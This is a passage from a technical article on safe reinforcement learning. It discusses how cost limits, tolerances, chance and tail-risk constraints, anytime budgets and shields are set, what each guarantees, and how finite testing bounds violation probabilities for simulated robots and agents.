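The last shape cannot be the true frontier if mixtures are allowed, because choosing at random, once per run, between policies from the two ends of the flat stretch would earn more on average than the policies measured in the middle. The dent may come from training that stopped short of the best policy, or from averaging and smoothing results that varied widely across seeds. Preliminary results with another learning algorithm, SAC, gave a less favourable curve for PointCircle1. A measured frontier therefore depends on the learning algorithm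 as well as the task, and a better algorithm might let the designer tighten the limit with less loss of reward.

### What a looser limit bought

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting λ. The first keeps λ fixed at the value where the measured cost curve crosses the limit. The second updates λ by gradient ascent, as the primal-dual loop does. The third uses PID control, a method from engineering that can respond to the current violation, the accumulated violation and how fast the violation is changing. They switched off the last of these responses in their experiments.

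For the navigation tasks, they used limits of 10 and 25. The fixed multiplier gave these averages:

| Task | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 43.42 | 3.91 | 45.16 | 4.75 |
| PointGoal1 | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| PointButton1 | 0.28 | 11.39 | 3.79 | 14.11 |
| PointPush1 | 0.88 | 11.88 | 4.96 | 28.05 |

In PointGoal1, where the robot has to reach a series of goals, the looser limit quadrupled the return. The costs were close to the two limits, so return rose by about 1.06 units per unit of cost between them. A designer who reserved one unit of cost as a safety margin would give up roughly one unit of return.

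The return in PointCircle1 hardly changed, but the two policies had costs of only 3.91 and 4.75, so this comparison doesn't measure how much return is gained by raising the limit from 10 to 25. The PID results are more informative. Return rose from 41.30 to 46.10 as cost rose from 4.10 to 23.37, a gain of about 0.25 units of return per unit of cost.

The value of λ that matched a given limit also varied. For a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 in PointPush1 to 4.33 in PointButton1, and for a limit of 10, from 1.07 in PointCircle1 to 7.95 in PointButton1. This supports the preference for limits over fixed penalties, since a penalty that suits one task would be far off in another. (These values are not directly prices in units of return, because the training procedure rescales the updates so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1.)

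### Which methods exceeded the limit

The limits for the velocity tasks were 25 and 400. The table below shows how many of the four tasks in each group had an average cost above the limit.

| Tasks and limit | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Navigation, 25 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Velocity, 25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Velocity, 400 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 16 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

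Gradient ascent met every limit of 10 or 400 but exceeded the limit of 25 in three of the four navigation tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the chosen limit. In six of the seven tasks where a method met the limit at both settings, the compliant method with the highest return differed between the two limits.

Some of these changes may be noise. For Hopper at a limit of 400, PID had a return of 1,713 and gradient ascent 1,683, with standard deviations of about 160 and 141 over ten seeds. The learners also fell short of the frontier. With gradient ascent, the return for the four-legged Ant was 3,387 under a limit of 25 but 2,727 under a limit of 400. Any policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the best achievable return cannot be lower under the looser limit.

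The ranking also depends on the tolerance. In PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit, with average costs of 25.48 for the fixed multiplier, 25.52 for gradient ascent and 30.84 for PID. With no tolerance, none of them qualifies. With a tolerance of 1, the fixed multiplier and gradient ascent qualify, and the fixed multiplier has the higher return, at 23.80. With a tolerance of 6, PID also qualifies and has the highest return, at 24.73.

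Ten runs are also too few to enforce a very small tolerance. The fixed multiplier's cost had a standard deviation of 1.82, which gives the average of 25.48 a standard error of about 0.58, so the true average could easily be below 25. Measuring it to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 50 runs. Ray and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that the average violation be zero "or within noise of zero", which makes the tolerance depend on the number of runs.

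Individual training runs can also exceed the limit when their average is within it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they need. A strict learner uses the same kind of margin, but here no theorem determines how large it must be. Practitioners can base its size on the spread between runs and the slope of the frontier. If the average cost is 25 and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2, lowering the average to 21 would keep about 98 per cent of runs below 25, provided that the costs are normally distributed and the spread stays the same. At the slope measured in PointGoal1, this would reduce a return of 24 by about 4.

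For future comparisons, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits, including at least one on a steep part of the task's frontier and one on a flatter part. Their suggested limits, none of which is 25, are 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

### Where the limit of 25 came from

The limit of 25 appears to go back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while they learn. The software reports costs but leaves the limit to the designer. In the accompanying experiments, Ray and colleagues used 25 for every constrained algorithm and gave no reason.

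Their episodes last 1,000 steps, and a step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a limit of 25 therefore allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5 per cent of steps. In the corridor example, where γ = 0.99, the same limit allows it for 25 per cent of discounted time. The cost of a step doesn't depend on the kind of unsafe event, so driving through a hazardous area and knocking over a vase each cost 1.

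Ray and colleagues used the same limit, 25, for three robots and two levels of difficulty. One of the Lagrangian methods earned 51 per cent of the return of a standard unconstrained learner in the environments with fewer obstacles, and 15 per cent in the crowded ones. With a four-legged robot, it earned only about 5 per cent over both levels. The same limit therefore did not create equally hard problems, but these percentages do not measure how restrictive it was in each case, because part of the difference comes from the difficulty of learning to walk safely.

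The choice of limit affects how algorithms compare because Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to respect the limit during training, kept 78 per cent of the unconstrained return on average. But it also kept about 59 per cent of the unconstrained learner's excess cost, so it ranked below Lagrangian methods that kept 24 and 33 per cent of the return and almost eliminated the excess cost. A much looser limit could have reversed this order.

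### Limits on how often something happens

A designer may find it easier to choose a frequency than a sum of costs. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2022, does this for characters in video games. One character learned to cross a complex map but kept jumping for no reason. The designers found it easier to specify that the character should jump at most 10 per cent of the time than to decide how large a penalty each jump deserved.

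The method allows only indicator costs, which are 1 when the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The designer can therefore set the limit as a percentage of discounted time. The same 10 per cent limit becomes d = 10 with γ = 0.99 and d = 100 with γ = 0.999. Besides the percentage, the designer needs only a program that can detect the behaviour.

The percentage still depends on what the program counts. Suppose the character makes 30 decisions a second and a jump lasts half a second. If every step in the air counts as jumping, a limit of 10 per cent allows one jump every five seconds. If only the take-off counts, the same limit allows three jumps a second, and it has no effect because the character can't jump that often.

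An indicator also does not measure severity. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises expected-cost limits in general for treating rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. A designer using frequency limits can respond by setting a separate limit for each behaviour, such as 10 per cent for jumping and 0.1 per cent for stepping into lava.

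However, limits that are reasonable separately can be very hard for an agent to learn to satisfy together. In a test with five limits, Ubisoft found that the usual Lagrangian method made the character so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal. Ubisoft added a constraint that requires success at the task itself, and a normalisation that keeps the multipliers from growing without bound. The character then learned to reach the goal under all the constraints. With five limits, the frontier is a surface in six dimensions, and tightening one limit may change how much reward the agent gives up to meet the other four.

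### Limits estimated from the environment

Sometimes the designer doesn't know the right limit because it depends on circumstances. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) give the examples of a self-driving car entering a country with different traffic laws and a trial of a new drug whose safe dose is unknown. In their model, the agent observes a noisy sample of the limit at every step, along with the reward and the constraint value. The limit is a minimum on the constraint reward, so a higher limit is stricter.

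The agent averages the samples from a fixed share of the episodes so far, such as the most recent half. This window grows as training continues, which makes the estimate more accurate. It also drops old data, so the estimate can follow gradual changes. The agent then adds a margin to the estimate for a pessimistic limit or subtracts it for an optimistic one. The pessimistic limit favours safety, while the optimistic limit encourages exploration and tends to earn more reward.

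For episodes of L steps, T episodes, m constraints and N relevant observations, the margin is the smaller of L and

L · √(4 · ln(mSALT/δ) / N).

With 50 states, four actions, one constraint, L = 100, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and is still about 9.4 when the agent has observed the same state-action pair at the same step in all 10,000 episodes. At the start, the pessimistic limit is therefore at least 100, which no policy can exceed. But the analysis of the pessimistic version assumes that some policy exceeds this limit with room to spare, which is plausible only after the agent has collected a good deal of data.

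Zuo and He prove bounds on the total loss of reward and the total constraint violation that grow roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of episodes, the same rate as for comparable methods with a known limit. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the bound on the average violation per episode. But their method estimates an existing limit from the agent's noisy observations. A car can infer a speed limit from road signs, but neither the corridor nor the people in it provide samples of how much crowding is acceptable, so someone still has to decide what the agent should treat as an observation of the limit.

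### Limits set at deployment

A designer can also postpone choosing the limit by training one policy that accepts it as an input. The operator can then try a limit of 25 in a quiet building and 10 in a busy one without retraining. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) presents such a method for learning from a fixed set of past data.

The learner first ignores the reward and estimates Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s. During a run, the agent tracks a budget b and chooses only among actions with Q(s, a) ≤ b. Training pairs the recorded transitions with many randomly chosen budgets so that the policy learns to use any budget.

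The budget is hard to update after a chance event. Suppose b = 25, γ = 0.99, and the robot takes an action that has no immediate cost and has Q = 20. It then reaches, with equal probability, a crowded area where the lowest expected future cost is 28.2 or an empty one where it is 12.2. Subtracting the immediate cost and dividing by γ would leave a budget of 25/0.99, or about 25.25, in both places. No action in the crowded area would fit this budget.

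Brahmanage and Kumar instead carry over the surplus. The new budget is the lowest expected cost in the next state plus (b − Q)/γ, which gives about 33.25 in the crowded area and 17.25 in the empty one. The average is again 25.25, and at least one action fits the budget in each area. They prove that any policy following this rule keeps its expected cost within the initial budget, as long as that budget is at least the lowest achievable cost. The proof assumes exact values of Q, which a learner can only estimate. The rule can also exclude some policies that the original limit would allow, so the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary.

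In tests on 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, with three limits and three random seeds, the average cost by group was 57, 67 and 81 per cent of the limit. This suggests that a higher return was possible within the limit. CDT, an earlier method that also accepts different limits, had higher returns in the first two groups but exceeded the limit there by an average of 6 and 4 per cent. A policy can break the strictest limit and still appear to comply on average if its cost is well below the loosest one, so an operator would want to see the cost at each limit separately.

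An adjustable policy lets the operator move along the frontier and see how much each limit reduces return. This makes the choice of limit better informed, but it also shifts the judgement about harm from the designer to the operator, who may have more reason to care about return.

### Limits that depend on their price

If the designer can put a value on harm, they can use the frontier to choose the limit. Let h(d) be the harm, in units of return, that the designer assigns to a limit of d. The best limit maximises R*(d) − h(d). On a smooth frontier, the slope of the frontier equals the slope of h at this limit, so raising the limit slightly would add about as much harm as return.

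Suppose the designer would like a limit of 10 and assigns a harm of h(d) = 0.005(d − 10)² to any looser limit d. In the example with three policies, loosening the limit from 10 to 20 raises the best return from 7 to 9 and adds 0.5 to the harm. Loosening it by one more unit would raise the return by 0.05 and the harm by about 0.1, so the designer stops at 20.

This approach is useful when the preferred limit turns out to be impossible to meet, or possible only with a very large loss of return, because it relaxes the limit gradually instead of treating it as all-or-nothing. But it also makes the permitted harm depend on how much return the harm brings. If the frontier had a slope of 0.3 throughout, the same function h would lead to a limit of 40. This dependence may be reasonable when the limit is on the robot's own energy use. It is harder to defend when the harm falls on people in the corridor,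 who gain nothing from the robot's return.

### Limits in safety-critical problems

Voloshin and colleagues object that limits on expected cost can be very hard to set and interpret, and that they are inappropriate in safety-critical problems. The experience with the limit of 25 supports the first objection. For the second, they note that a CMDP restricts violations only in expectation, but they do not develop the argument. They instead maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, which requires no limit.

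In one of their examples, a computer sends a packet to another computer by one of two routes. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives untouched. The formula requires the packet to stay safe throughout, so the satisfaction probability is 0 on the first route and 1 − p on the second, and maximising it selects the second. To get the same result by minimising an average cost, a designer would have to assign a higher cost to a received packet than to a stolen one, which is absurd.

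However, maximising the probability also fixes a trade-off. It always selects the best available policy, even if that policy isn't good enough to use. For example, it would select the second route even if p were 0.99 and the hacker stole nearly every packet. A CMDP could assign a cost of 1 to every packet that a hacker reads or steals, with a limit of 0.05. It would select the second route if p were 0.03 but reject both routes if p were 0.99, so the designer would know to look for another way to send the packet.

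A strict ranking lets no saving in cost offset a loss of satisfaction probability, but in practice the learner needs a tolerance. In the algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues, this tolerance sets the trade-off between the two, because the cap on the cost of a failed run is inversely proportional to it. With the earlier cap of 2,500 for a tolerance of 0.02, one percentage point of satisfaction probability is worth 25 units of cost. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is worth only 5. A designer who chooses the tolerance only to save samples therefore also changes how much cost the learner will accept to avoid a failure.

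## What does meeting a tolerance guarantee?

A policy within its tolerances has an expected return and an expected cost close to their targets. Both are averages, so some runs can still have very high costs. The guarantee also depends on how the designer discounts and scales the costs, and it can fail if the training data were unrepresentative. Stronger requirements apply to single runs or to every moment of a run, but meeting them can take more data or computation, or reduce the return further.

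### Averages and single runs

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 95 per cent of its runs and 500 in the others. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so it meets a limit of 25 without using any constraint tolerance. A policy with a cost of 26 in every run exceeds the limit, although many designers would prefer it.

Two other kinds of requirement can distinguish such policies. A chance constraint restricts the share of runs whose cost exceeds the limit. A tail-risk limit restricts the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst runs. At a level of 0.1, these are the highest-cost tenth of runs.

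| Cost of a run | Expected cost | Runs above 25 | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every run | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 0 in 95% of runs, 500 in 5% | 25 | 5% | 250 |
| 10 in half of the runs, 30 in the other half | 20 | 50% | 30 |

The third policy has the lowest expected cost but exceeds 25 most often. If 25 is the charge in the robot's battery, every run above 25 leaves the robot stranded, so the third policy is the worst. If the cost measures minutes of crowding in the corridor, the second policy's runs with a cost of 500 are more serious.

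A limit on the CVaR implies a chance constraint. If the average cost of the worst tenth of runs is at most 25, no more than a tenth of runs can cost more than 25. The reverse is false, because a chance constraint does not restrict how far a run may exceed the limit.

An expected-cost limit restricts bad runs to some extent. Since costs are never negative, a policy with an expected cost of 25 can cost 500 or more in at most one run out of twenty. But this reasoning gives weak guarantees. To ensure that at most one run in a thousand costs more than 25, a designer relying on it would need an expected-cost limit of 0.025, which is impossible in a building where every policy has an expected cost of at least 20.

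### Discounting and scale

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for only about 0.7 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of its full value. If the robot spends the second half of a 1,000-step run in the corridor, the discounted cost is about 0.65, far below a limit of 25, but the undiscounted cost is 500.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the programs they tested train their value functions on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up the costs of an episode without discounting. A designer can reduce this mismatch by giving costs their own discount factor, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) do in their definitions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With a factor of 0.999, a cost at step 500 still counts for 61 per cent of its undiscounted value. However, the usual Lagrangian method combines reward and cost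 into a single reward, which works directly only if both have the same discount factor.

How strict a tolerance is also depends on the scale of the returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, so a tolerance of 1 is 1 per cent of the range. With γ = 0.999, it is 0.1 per cent. Some papers multiply all returns by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 1 then allows any policy. Vaswani and colleagues point out that their sample bounds can't be compared directly with some earlier ones because of this difference in scale. Their bound for relaxed feasibility, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), becomes SA/((1 − γ)ε²) if ε is a fraction of the range. Both expressions give the same number of samples for the same accuracy, but putting the same value of ε into both at γ = 0.99 gives answers that differ by a factor of 10,000.

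A tolerance can also be large compared with its target. A constraint tolerance of 1 adds 4 per cent to a limit of 25 but triples a limit of 0.5. If the best policy fails in one run out of a thousand, a tolerance of 0.01 on the satisfaction probability allows eleven failures in a thousand.

### Three probabilities

A statement such as "safe with 95 per cent probability" could refer to any of three things:

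- The violation probability, p, is the chance that a single run of the finished policy breaks the specification.
- The confidence parameter, δ, is the permitted chance that learning fails.
- The test error is the chance that a bad policy passes a test with finitely many runs.

Papers use δ for different probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues use it for the chance that learning fails. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses δ for the permitted violation probability and ζ for the chance that learning fails. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use δ for the confidence, so a δ of 0.95 is desirable in their paper but undesirable in the other two.

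Suppose p is at most 0.001 when learning succeeds, and δ is 0.05. If a manufacturer trains one robot and runs it once, the risk of a violation can be as high as 0.051, almost all of it because learning may have failed. More runs do not average out this risk. If the manufacturer copies the policy to 1,000 robots, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that all of them have a bad policy.

A small violation probability also adds up over repeated runs. With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs is

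1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To keep the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs below 5 per cent, p must be at most about 0.00005. If violations cluster, for example on days when the floor is wet, this chance is lower, but at p = 0.001 the expected number in 1,000 runs is still one.

### What a finite test can show

A policy with a violation probability of 0.001 completes n independent runs without a violation with probability 0.999ⁿ. That probability falls to 0.05 after about 3,000 runs. A tester who sees no violation in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the violation probability is below 0.001. If the test is designed to allow one violation, the tester needs about 4,700 runs to reach the same conclusion.

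As a rule of thumb, n runs without a violation show that p is below about 3/n. A hundred such runs show only that p is below about 3 per cent, which is not enough to establish that it meets a requirement of 0.1 per cent.

A policy that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If the true violation probability is 0.0005, half the permitted value, the policy has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. At 0.0001, the chance is 74 per cent. A designer who wants to demonstrate a rate below 0.001 therefore needs a policy whose true rate is much lower.

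Testing many policies and keeping one that passes makes the result less reliable. If a designer tests 20 policies that each have a violation probability of 0.001, the probability that at least one passes the 3,000-run test is 0.64. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs restores the original 5 per cent error rate. One of Lu and Yi's algorithms independently validates every accepted policy.

Expected costs can be even harder to test. The policy that incurs a cost of 500 in 5 per cent of its runs has a 36 per cent chance of incurring no cost in 20 test runs. Its cost per run has a standard deviation of about 109, so estimating the average to within 1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 runs. All these figures assume that the test conditions match those in which the robot will work.

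### Chance constraints

Limiting the expected cost can also limit the probability of violating a requirement such as "never enter the stairwell". Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in the stairwell. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one such step is never higher than the expected number of such steps. If the expected cost is at most 0.001, the violation probability is also at most 0.001.

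This can be far too cautious. If the robot enters the stairwell in one run out of a thousand but stays there for 100 steps, the expected number of violating steps per run is 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the overestimate by counting only the first violation, without discounting, so the expected count equals the violation probability. They show that in a finite environment, if an optimal safe policy exists and the total reward is well behaved, a once-per-run mixture of at most two deterministic policies is enough. Each policy may use the automaton's state as memory.

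Discounting weakens the connection between a limit on expected cost and the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.001 over 500 steps, a designer would need to limit the expected discounted cost to about 0.0000066. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply a probabilistic constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

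Lu and Yi study a more general chance constraint, which requires the discounted cost of a run to be at most d with probability at least 1 − p. Policies with the same occupancy measure can differ widely in how much their cost varies between runs. The occupancy measure therefore does not determine this probability, so the linear program for expected-cost limits no longer works. The best action can also depend on how much of the limit the robot has already used.

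The method adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d, and the learner subtracts the discounted cost of each step. A table records the probability that the budget will run out, given the state, the remaining budget and the time. The learner fills in the table backwards from the last step, using the worst transition probabilities consistent with its data. It rounds the initial budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only overestimate the risk.

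For problems in which each action has only a few possible next states, the method needs about this many samples, up to constants and logarithms:

SA · (1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)).

The return tolerance is ε, and ρ is a safety margin. The learned policy must satisfy the original constraint, but its return is compared only with policies whose violation probability, measured with rounding, is at least ρ below the permitted value. It must come close to the best return among those policies. In the building with 50 squares and four actions, with γ = 0.99 and ε just below 1, the first term is about 200 million. The second is also 200 million for ρ = 0.01, but 20 billion for ρ = 0.001. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound, so no learner can avoid either term in the worst case.

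The first term is the same as for relaxed feasibility under an expected-cost limit. Restricting the probability of bad runs therefore need not take much more data than restricting the average cost, unless the margin is very small. The computation can be very large, however. With d = 25, the rounding in the proof gives about 320,000 budget levels and 1,400 time steps, so a table for 50 squares would have more than 20 billion entries. Lu and Yi also assume that a planner can find a near-optimal policy among those that pass the test, and they do not claim that this is possible in polynomial time.

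### Limits on the tail

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth of episodes for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on undiscounted cost. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes. On PointGoal1, Constrained Policy Optimization met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three-quarters of the total cost. The other results exceeded the limit even on average. Across all tasks and algorithms, the average of the worst tenth ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

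They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1, including one that gave the policy its remaining budget as an input. None brought the average of the worst tenth below 25. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but that average stayed above about 130.

Results were better for simulated running robots. On the two locomotion tasks with the worst initial tails, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit without making the return collapse. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when safe episodes with a high return are already common. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or had low returns. Each result for the standard algorithms comes from only one to four training runs, but this limited evidence suggests that a stricter limit does not make up for lacking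 a policy that can do the task safely.

### Budgets that hold at every moment

A van whose expected fuel consumption fits its tank can still run out of fuel. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget B at every step of every run, with probability 1. They treat refuelling as a negative cost, so a van's total for the trip can be within budget even if its tank would have been empty halfway. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) makes a similar distinction between meeting a total budget and staying within a steadily growing allowance.

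The policy must track how much of the budget it has used. Suppose the budget is 10 units and the first part of the trip uses 4 or 8, depending on traffic. For the second part, the van can take a fast road that uses 6 units or a slow one that uses 2. A policy that tracks consumption can choose the fast road when the first part used 4 units. Without tracking, the policy must always choose the slow road, because the first part may have used 8 units, and 8 + 6 would exceed the budget.

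McMahan and Zhu therefore add the running total to the state and remove every action that could push it above the budget. This leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy, but solving it becomes difficult when there are many possible totals. If costs are nonnegative whole numbers and the budget is 25, there are only 26 totals, but with arbitrary decimal costs the number can double at every step. In their experiments, the exact method already took about a minute for 15 steps.

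Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard because the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step, the agent packs an item or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard, so accepting a lower return does not make the problem easy.

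McMahan and Zhu instead allow a small overrun:

- An additive approximation keeps the running total at or below B + ε.
- A relative approximation keeps it at or below B(1 + ε), for a positive budget.

For the additive version, the algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps. With ε = 1 and H = 100, it records a cost of 0.257 as 0.25. Rounding removes less than 0.01 per step, so the true total is at most 1 higher than the recorded one. Because rounding never increases a cost, every policy that meets the original budget B still meets it after rounding, and the return is at least as high as the best return within B. The relative version uses multiples of εB/H. For a fixed number of budgets, both versions run in polynomial time if the largest single cost is not too large.

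The designer can keep the true total from ever exceeding B by running the same algorithm with a smaller budget, B − ε for the additive version or B/(1 + ε) for the relative one. With B = 25, an additive ε of 1 gives a budget of 24, and a relative ε of 0.04 gives about 24.04. The return is then only guaranteed to match the best return under the smaller budget, which can be much lower than the best under B. If the van's only profitable trip uses exactly 25 units, a budget of 24 may leave it with no profit. Under an expected-cost limit, the designer could reduce this loss by mixing the two policies, but here every policy in the mixture would have to meet the budget.

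In experiments on random knapsack problems with up to 50 steps and a relative ε of 0.1, the policies with and without an overrun had similar returns even in the worst trials. Reducing the budget therefore lowered returns only slightly in these problems. The approximation handled 100 steps in about two seconds, but that test used a budget of 100 and costs of at most 1 per step, so the budget could not restrict the agent.

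McMahan covers these constraints together with expected-cost ones in his work on deterministic policies.

### Guarantees during training

"Anytime" can also refer to the training process. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word for an algorithm that satisfies an expected-cost constraint at every iteration with a prescribed confidence. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy selected for execution meets the expected-cost limit. Under either guarantee, a single run may still exceed the limit, as the 2026 paper states explicitly.

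Mestres and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to chance constraints. Over K updates, their confidence is 1 − Kδ′, where δ′ is the permitted chance of failure per update. For 1,000 updates and an overall confidence of 0.95, δ′ must be 0.00005. If the constraint limits the probability of a violation and the error parameter is 0.01, their formula requires at least 226,000 runs per update. A second condition, on the accuracy of the gradients, can require many more runs, and that number grows with the number of policy parameters.

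The policy may still exceed the constraint by an amount that depends on the sampling error and any bias in the estimates. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias. Designers can tighten the constraint to compensate if they know a bound on both. Mestres and colleagues also trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

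A bound on the total violation during training, such as the one Zuo and He prove, is a weaker guarantee because a few very bad episodes can account for most of the total.

### What a shield guarantees

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps the probability of a violation in each run at or below p for every policy that obeys it, both during and after training. The confidence in this guarantee, 0.95 in their experiments, depends only on the data used to build the shield, so it does not fall as the policy is updated.

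The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designer has data about the effects of each action, from a simulator or earlier runs.
- A finite model captures everything that matters for safety. For the robot, it might include the position and the state of the floor but leave out the reward.
- The designer knows which transitions are possible, or knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.
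- Some policy meets the limit p even under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. Otherwise, no shield exists.

The third assumption is necessary because data alone cannot rule out a rare transition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each transition probability and divide the total permitted error of 0.05 among all transitions. The building with 50 squares and four actions has up to 10,000 transitions, so each interval may fail with probability 0.000005. If a slip never occurs in 12,900 samples, the upper end of its interval is still about 0.001. At that worst-case probability, a robot that stays on the landing forever would eventually fall, so the shield could not allow it to stay.

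In one of the test environments, a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left too much uncertainty to build a shield. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact could be built from less data, but they often violated the safety requirement when there were few samples.

The value of p also matters. The media-streaming tests required the safety formula to be satisfied with probability at least 0.5, so a policy that failed in half of its episodes would count as safe. The reported satisfaction rates come from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds. For a requirement of 0.5, 12 successes out of 15 are enough to show at the 95 per cent level that the policy meets it. For a strict requirement, 15 episodes are too few, because even 15 successes show only that the violation probability is below about 18 per cent. The formal guarantee depends on the assumptions,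 not on this test. It also applies to each episode separately, so with p = 0.001, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 training episodes can be as high as 63 per cent.

### What to state with a tolerance

To make a tolerance interpretable, a paper or safety report needs to state:

- whether the constraint applies to the expected cost, the share of bad runs, the worst runs or every moment of every run;
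- the limit, the cost of a single step, the discount factor and the length of a run;
- the tolerance on the constraint and the tolerance on return, including whether each is absolute or relative and which policy's return serves as the comparison;
- the permitted violation probability, per step, per run or over the system's lifetime, and separately the chance that learning fails;
- whether the guarantee covers every policy used in training or only the final one, and what it assumes about the environment;
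- the number of test runs and violations, the test conditions, and whether the designer chose the policy before or after seeing the results.
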